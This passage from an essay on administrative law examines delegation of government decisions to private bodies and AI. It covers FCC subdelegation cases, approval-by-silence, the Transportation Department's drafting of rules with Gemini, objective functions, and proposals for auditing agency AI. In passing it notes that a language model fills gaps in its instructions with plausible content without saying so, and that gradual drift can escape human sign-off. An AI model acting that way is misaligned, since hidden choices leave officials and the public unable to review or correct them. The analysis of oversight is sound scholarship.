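The FCC said that the states were only finding facts. The judges disagreed, because the states were defining markets and applying the word "impaired" to them. The FCC had also kept some supervision by letting anyone unhappy with a state's decision ask the FCC for a ruling, but it did not promise to answer. The judges held that a vague claim to have the last word does not make an unlawful subdelegation lawful.

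If the benefits office were a federal agency, the software supplier would be an outside party, but software running on the agency's own computers would not, because software is not a party. If the supplier defines hardship inside the program and can change the definition in an update, its position is uncomfortably like that of the states drawing their markets.

### The company behind the phone charge

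In 2025 the Supreme Court considered a case about a private company that had worked for the FCC for nearly thirty years. American phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC sets the share of revenue they must pay by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international calls. If expected costs are $2 billion and expected revenue is $8 billion, the share is 25%, and a company with $10 million in revenue pays $2.5 million. Most customers see the charge on their bills.

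The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit corporation, makes both forecasts. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, challenged the charge together with a phone company and some consumers. In July 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled for them, nine to seven. According to Communications Daily's *5th Circuit Sides With Consumers' Research in USF Contributions Challenge* (2024), the court held that USAC in practice set the charge, and that the FCC had never substantively changed USAC's figure before the lawsuit.

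The Supreme Court reversed this ruling by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, compared two coal cases. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a federal agency approved, rejected or changed them. The phone charge resembled the second scheme because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and reviews its actions afresh if anyone complains.

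The majority also looked at the company's work. Adding up the revenue figures that phone companies submit is arithmetic. Forecasting the costs takes more effort, but FCC rules fix who qualifies for a subsidy and how to calculate it. If a rule is unclear or doesn't cover a situation, the company must ask the FCC instead of deciding for itself.

That last duty would be good to impose on software. Under it, the Italian programmer who had to choose the order of two lines would have sent the question back to the ministry. The duty is difficult to impose on a language model, which usually fills a gap in its instructions with something plausible and may not mention having done so.

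### Fourteen days

Under the FCC's regulations, the published charge is "deemed approved" if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The challengers read this as letting a private company's figures take effect without any action by the agency.

Kagan's answer is that the FCC acts before the 14 days begin. The company sends in its cost forecast at least 60 days before the quarter starts and its revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews them, changes them if necessary, calculates the charge and publishes it. The 14 days that follow give the FCC a last chance to change its mind.

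The challengers also argued that approval is a rubber stamp if it always comes. Kagan replied that it doesn't matter how often the FCC changes the figures, because they cannot take effect without its approval, "regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rate of changes could mean the FCC isn't paying attention, but it could also mean that the company showed it the figures informally beforehand, or that the task is so narrow that there is little to dispute. The rate at which an official overrides a program's recommendations is ambiguous in the same way.

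Justice Gorsuch, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought that Congress had unlawfully given the FCC the power to tax, so he did not need to decide whether the FCC had given too much power to the company. He did note that most of the company's directors represent phone companies or groups that benefit from the subsidies, and that the charge had risen from under 4% of revenue in 1998 to nearly 37%, partly because the revenue it is based on has shrunk.

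The dissent notes in a footnote that the challengers had not pressed the argument that won in *U.S. Telecom*, that the statute gives the FCC no authority to pass its responsibilities to a private corporation. They have since raised it in a new Fifth Circuit case, where their *Petitioners Brief* of January 2026 argues that the FCC had no statutory authority to create or appoint the company. The FCC (2026) defended the appointment in March, and a brief by NTCA (2026), an association of rural phone companies, defends the 14-day step. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

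### If an AI's proposals took effect by silence

The majority's reasoning would not support an arrangement in which an AI system proposes amendments to an agency's rulebook and each one takes effect after 14 days unless an official objects. Kagan relied on the review that came before the 14 days, and the AI's amendments would get no such review. The arrangement is closer to the one the D.C. Circuit struck down, where a state's decision stood unless the FCC chose to respond to a complaint.

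A requirement of express approval also has a practical advantage. Suppose the system proposes 300 amendments in two weeks and a proper check takes half an hour. An official working 75 hours in that time can check 150. If each amendment needs her approval, the other 150 wait. If silence counts as approval, they become law unread, and if the system proposes 600, 450 do. Approval by silence therefore gives the system more power when the official is overloaded, and a well-meaning manager would cause this by asking for more proposals.

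When an official approves amendments by not objecting, there is also no record of whether she reviewed them. A record that she approved 300 amendments in an hour would embarrass the agency in court, but if she did nothing, the agency can claim that she read them all and had no objection.

Approval by silence can still be reasonable where a person has already decided, or where anyone can recheck the result. If the benefits office's payment table rises each year with an official price index, the office could publish the new table and let it take effect if nobody complains within two weeks. The FCC's charge is a little harder to check because somebody has to forecast the costs. But it is one number a quarter, with published supporting documents, and companies that can afford lawyers have billions of dollars a year at stake. Three hundred amendments drafted in two weeks would get much less scrutiny.

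Even where an agency requires an official's approval, the constitutional test is easy to meet. Clicking "approve" counts as approval, even if the official does it 200 times a day. Any stricter limit has to come from the statute that grants the power or from the general law on how agencies make decisions.

### Twenty minutes with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft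 out of Gemini, and that "we want good enough". One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

The department did not comment. Two senior officials elsewhere in the administration doubted its claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. Later documents confirm part of the story. The Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, issued in July, sets "Use AI when appropriate" as the default and commits the department to "human-centered AI". In August, Lee (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the department uses AI to sort public comments on its proposals. Neither shows how many rules Gemini has drafted or how closely anyone checked them.

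Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and explain the final rule in its preamble. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the reasoning is poor. Ascher (2026) warned in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that AI-drafted rules run this risk. There seems to be no lawsuit over one so far. This is little evidence that such rules are lawful, since a challenger would first need a published rule and a reason to suspect that the agency used AI to write it, and American courts seldom let challengers question officials about their deliberations.

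Under *U.S. Telecom*, a draft from Gemini would at most be advice. Agency heads have always signed rules that others drafted, so a department that decides what it wants, has Gemini write it up and checks the text is probably safe. The situation is different if an official gives Gemini only a topic and accepts the result. Suppose Gemini proposes a shut-off valve every ten miles along gas pipelines. Somebody has to be able to explain why the distance is ten miles and not fifteen. If the only explanation is one Gemini wrote to go with the number, the department's written reason is one that nobody there ever held.

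Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that an agency must give its true reasons and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. This rule was aimed at lawyers who invent a better justification after an agency is sued, but it also fits AI-generated preambles. The December demonstration was not reassuring. The presenter reportedly described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", and one employee recalled that Gemini's sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation, which suggests that it explained a rule nobody had chosen yet.

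The case for using AI is stronger for handling public comments. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a recent change to the limit on fine-particle air pollution that altered one number, took three years and drew 700,000 comments. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 11,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Software that groups identical letters saves most of that time without deciding anything.

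Sorting comments by whether they support the rule is riskier. An engineer might write that she welcomes the pipeline proposal but that the valve it requires jams in hard frost. A sentiment tool would count her as a supporter. The department needs to answer her point about frost, and will do so only if a person sees it.

### Testing the objective function

The academic debate predates chatbots that can draft regulations. In a 2016 essay, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a judge on California's highest court, warned about "cyberdelegation". He was concerned that agencies relying on software might lose the human deliberation that is supposed to justify their power, and that software that supports a decision can be hard to tell apart from software that makes it. The gradual slide to 200 approvals a day is an example of the second problem.

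Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were more optimistic in their 2017 article *Regulating by Robot*. According to Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the article sets out conditions under which machine learning can be compatible with the duty to give reasons and with court review. One of its arguments concerns the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may give an agency discretion only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Machine learning needs an *objective function*, a formula for the quantity the software should maximise or minimise. People must write that formula, and Coglianese and Lehr argue that it can serve as a more exact principle than most statutes contain.

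The standard is easy to meet. *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In the phone-charge case, the majority accepted an instruction to raise "sufficient" funds, read together with the Act's guidance on whom and what to subsidise.

An invented example shows how much a formula can settle. Suppose Congress tells the Department of Transportation to cap the speed of heavy trucks at a level that improves safety at reasonable cost. The department asks software to find the speed *s* with the lowest total cost:

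total cost(*s*) = V × D(*s*) + W × H(*s*)

D(*s*) is the number of deaths a year that a crash model predicts at that speed. H(*s*) is the number of extra hours drivers would spend on the road compared with a cap of 70 mph. V is the value the department puts on preventing one death, and W is the value of an hour, here $30.

| Cap | Deaths a year | Extra hours | Total cost if V is $10 million | Total cost if V is $14 million |
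|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 400 | 60 million | $5.80 billion | $7.40 billion |
| 65 mph | 450 | 28 million | $5.34 billion | $7.14 billion |
| 70 mph | 520 | 0 | $5.20 billion | $7.28 billion |

Once the department has set the values and forecasts, the formula determines the result, which is 70 mph at $10 million and 65 mph at $14 million. Anyone can redo the calculation, and a haulage company's lobbyist cannot get an exception from the software. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, one of the Court's guardrails for delegation is whether the courts and the public can find out if the agency followed the law. Compliance is much easier to check with the formula than with "reasonable cost".

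But people have to choose V, and the choice changes the law. That choice is easier to see than the ones built into the crash model. With V at $14 million, the cap is 65 mph only if the model predicts fewer than 460 deaths. A model that used different years of data, or treated icy roads differently, might predict 465, and the cap would go back to 70. Two competent analysts could easily differ by 15 deaths, so by the two-programmer test from the Italian example, whoever builds the model makes part of the decision.

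The formula also doesn't cover speeds nobody listed, such as 67 mph, or a lower cap at night. It counts the deaths of a truck driver and a child in a car equally, which may well be right but is a moral position. It leaves out pollution and the small firms that might close.

Coglianese and Lehr's defenders could fairly answer that human analysts make all these choices too, and that courts accept their forecasts. The formula even helps, because an official can run it with 450 deaths and then with 465 and see that the crash model matters as much as the value of a life, which would be hard to learn from an ordinary memo.

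The argument is weaker on the law. The intelligible principle has to come from Congress, and in this example the department wrote the formula. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by adopting its own limits. The statute's validity therefore depends on whether "reasonable cost" is an adequate principle without the formula. Congress could put the formula in the Act, but it rarely writes such formulas.

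The argument is therefore more useful for showing that the department has kept the decision rather than passed it to software or a supplier. Used this way, it works much like the criteria in *Morton*, the Canadian salmon case. An official who picks V, approves the crash model and checks how sensitive the answer is has decided the cap, but one who picks V and buys the crash model without examining it has decided only about half of it. Like the states' definitions of markets, a forecast of deaths looks like fact-finding but can determine the outcome.

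None of this helps with Gemini. A language model learns to predict text, and further training steers it towards answers that people or automated tests rate highly. Road safety at reasonable cost is not an objective of either stage. If an official asks for a good rule on truck speeds, the draft will contain a balance between lives and hours that nobody wrote down. She could ask the model for its value of V, but she would have no guarantee that the draft depends on that figure.

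### Dossiers, triggers and audits

Caputo's 2025 paper is about using AI to govern AI, for example to set the thresholds at which a company must test a new system for dangerous abilities. It draws on administrative law because legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. Caputo proposes delegating to AI for limited purposes and with clear guidance, requiring reasons and public participation, and barring AI from deciding some subjects alone. An AI could do the technical work of setting testing thresholds, while an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result.

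In this scheme, a decision's importance matters more than whether it involves discretion. Caputo thinks AI could reasonably decide how a company divides its limited staff for safety testing, if the system gives reasons for its decisions and people sign off on "huge shifts". The benefits office's investigation queue involves the same kind of decision, and there the sign-off rule could miss gradual changes. A program that moves 4% of the investigations towards one group of claimants each month never makes a huge shift, but after a year it has moved 48%. The office would have to measure changes against a fixed starting point as well as against the previous month.

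Caputo acknowledges that the comparison with agencies also has limits. Reasons and procedures restrain an agency partly because its staff can be fired and people can sue it. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's workings could eventually give more assurance about its reasons than anyone has about those of human officials. If so, the main objection to a generated preamble would weaken, though an official would still have to agree with the reasons.

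In the 2026 paper, Caputo argues that government needs expertise to handle complex problems, but that this expertise makes its work harder for courts and the public to follow. The Supreme Court has responded by moving power to institutions it finds easier to understand. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ended protection from presidential dismissal for the heads of many independent agencies. Meanwhile, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

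Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and courts could read it as part of the record. An agency would have to go through a formal process again when an update to its system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its system properly, whereas in the past they deferred to its expertise.

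The rule on updates is the most valuable of these for an office that uses AI every day. In the truck example, if a new version of the crash model predicts 465 deaths instead of 450, the lawful speed of every truck in the country changes, though nobody has amended the regulation. Under Caputo's proposal, the department would have to treat the new version as a change in the rule. The hard part is noticing such a change, because the department would need to run the old and new versions side by side and decide beforehand how large a difference counts.

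Deference to audits suits repeated decisions better than single ones. An audit of 10,000 benefit payments can show how often the program is wrong, and the office can rely on that error rate when it makes the next payment. A regulation on pipeline valves is a single decision. Even if Gemini had drafted a hundred earlier rules well, the court would still need to know why the distance is ten miles. An audit also measures only performance, which Abiri distinguishes from whether people accept a system's right to decide. A landowner beside the pipeline has more reason to accept a distance she thinks is wrong if an official chose it after reading her comment than if the department can tell her only that its software usually does well.
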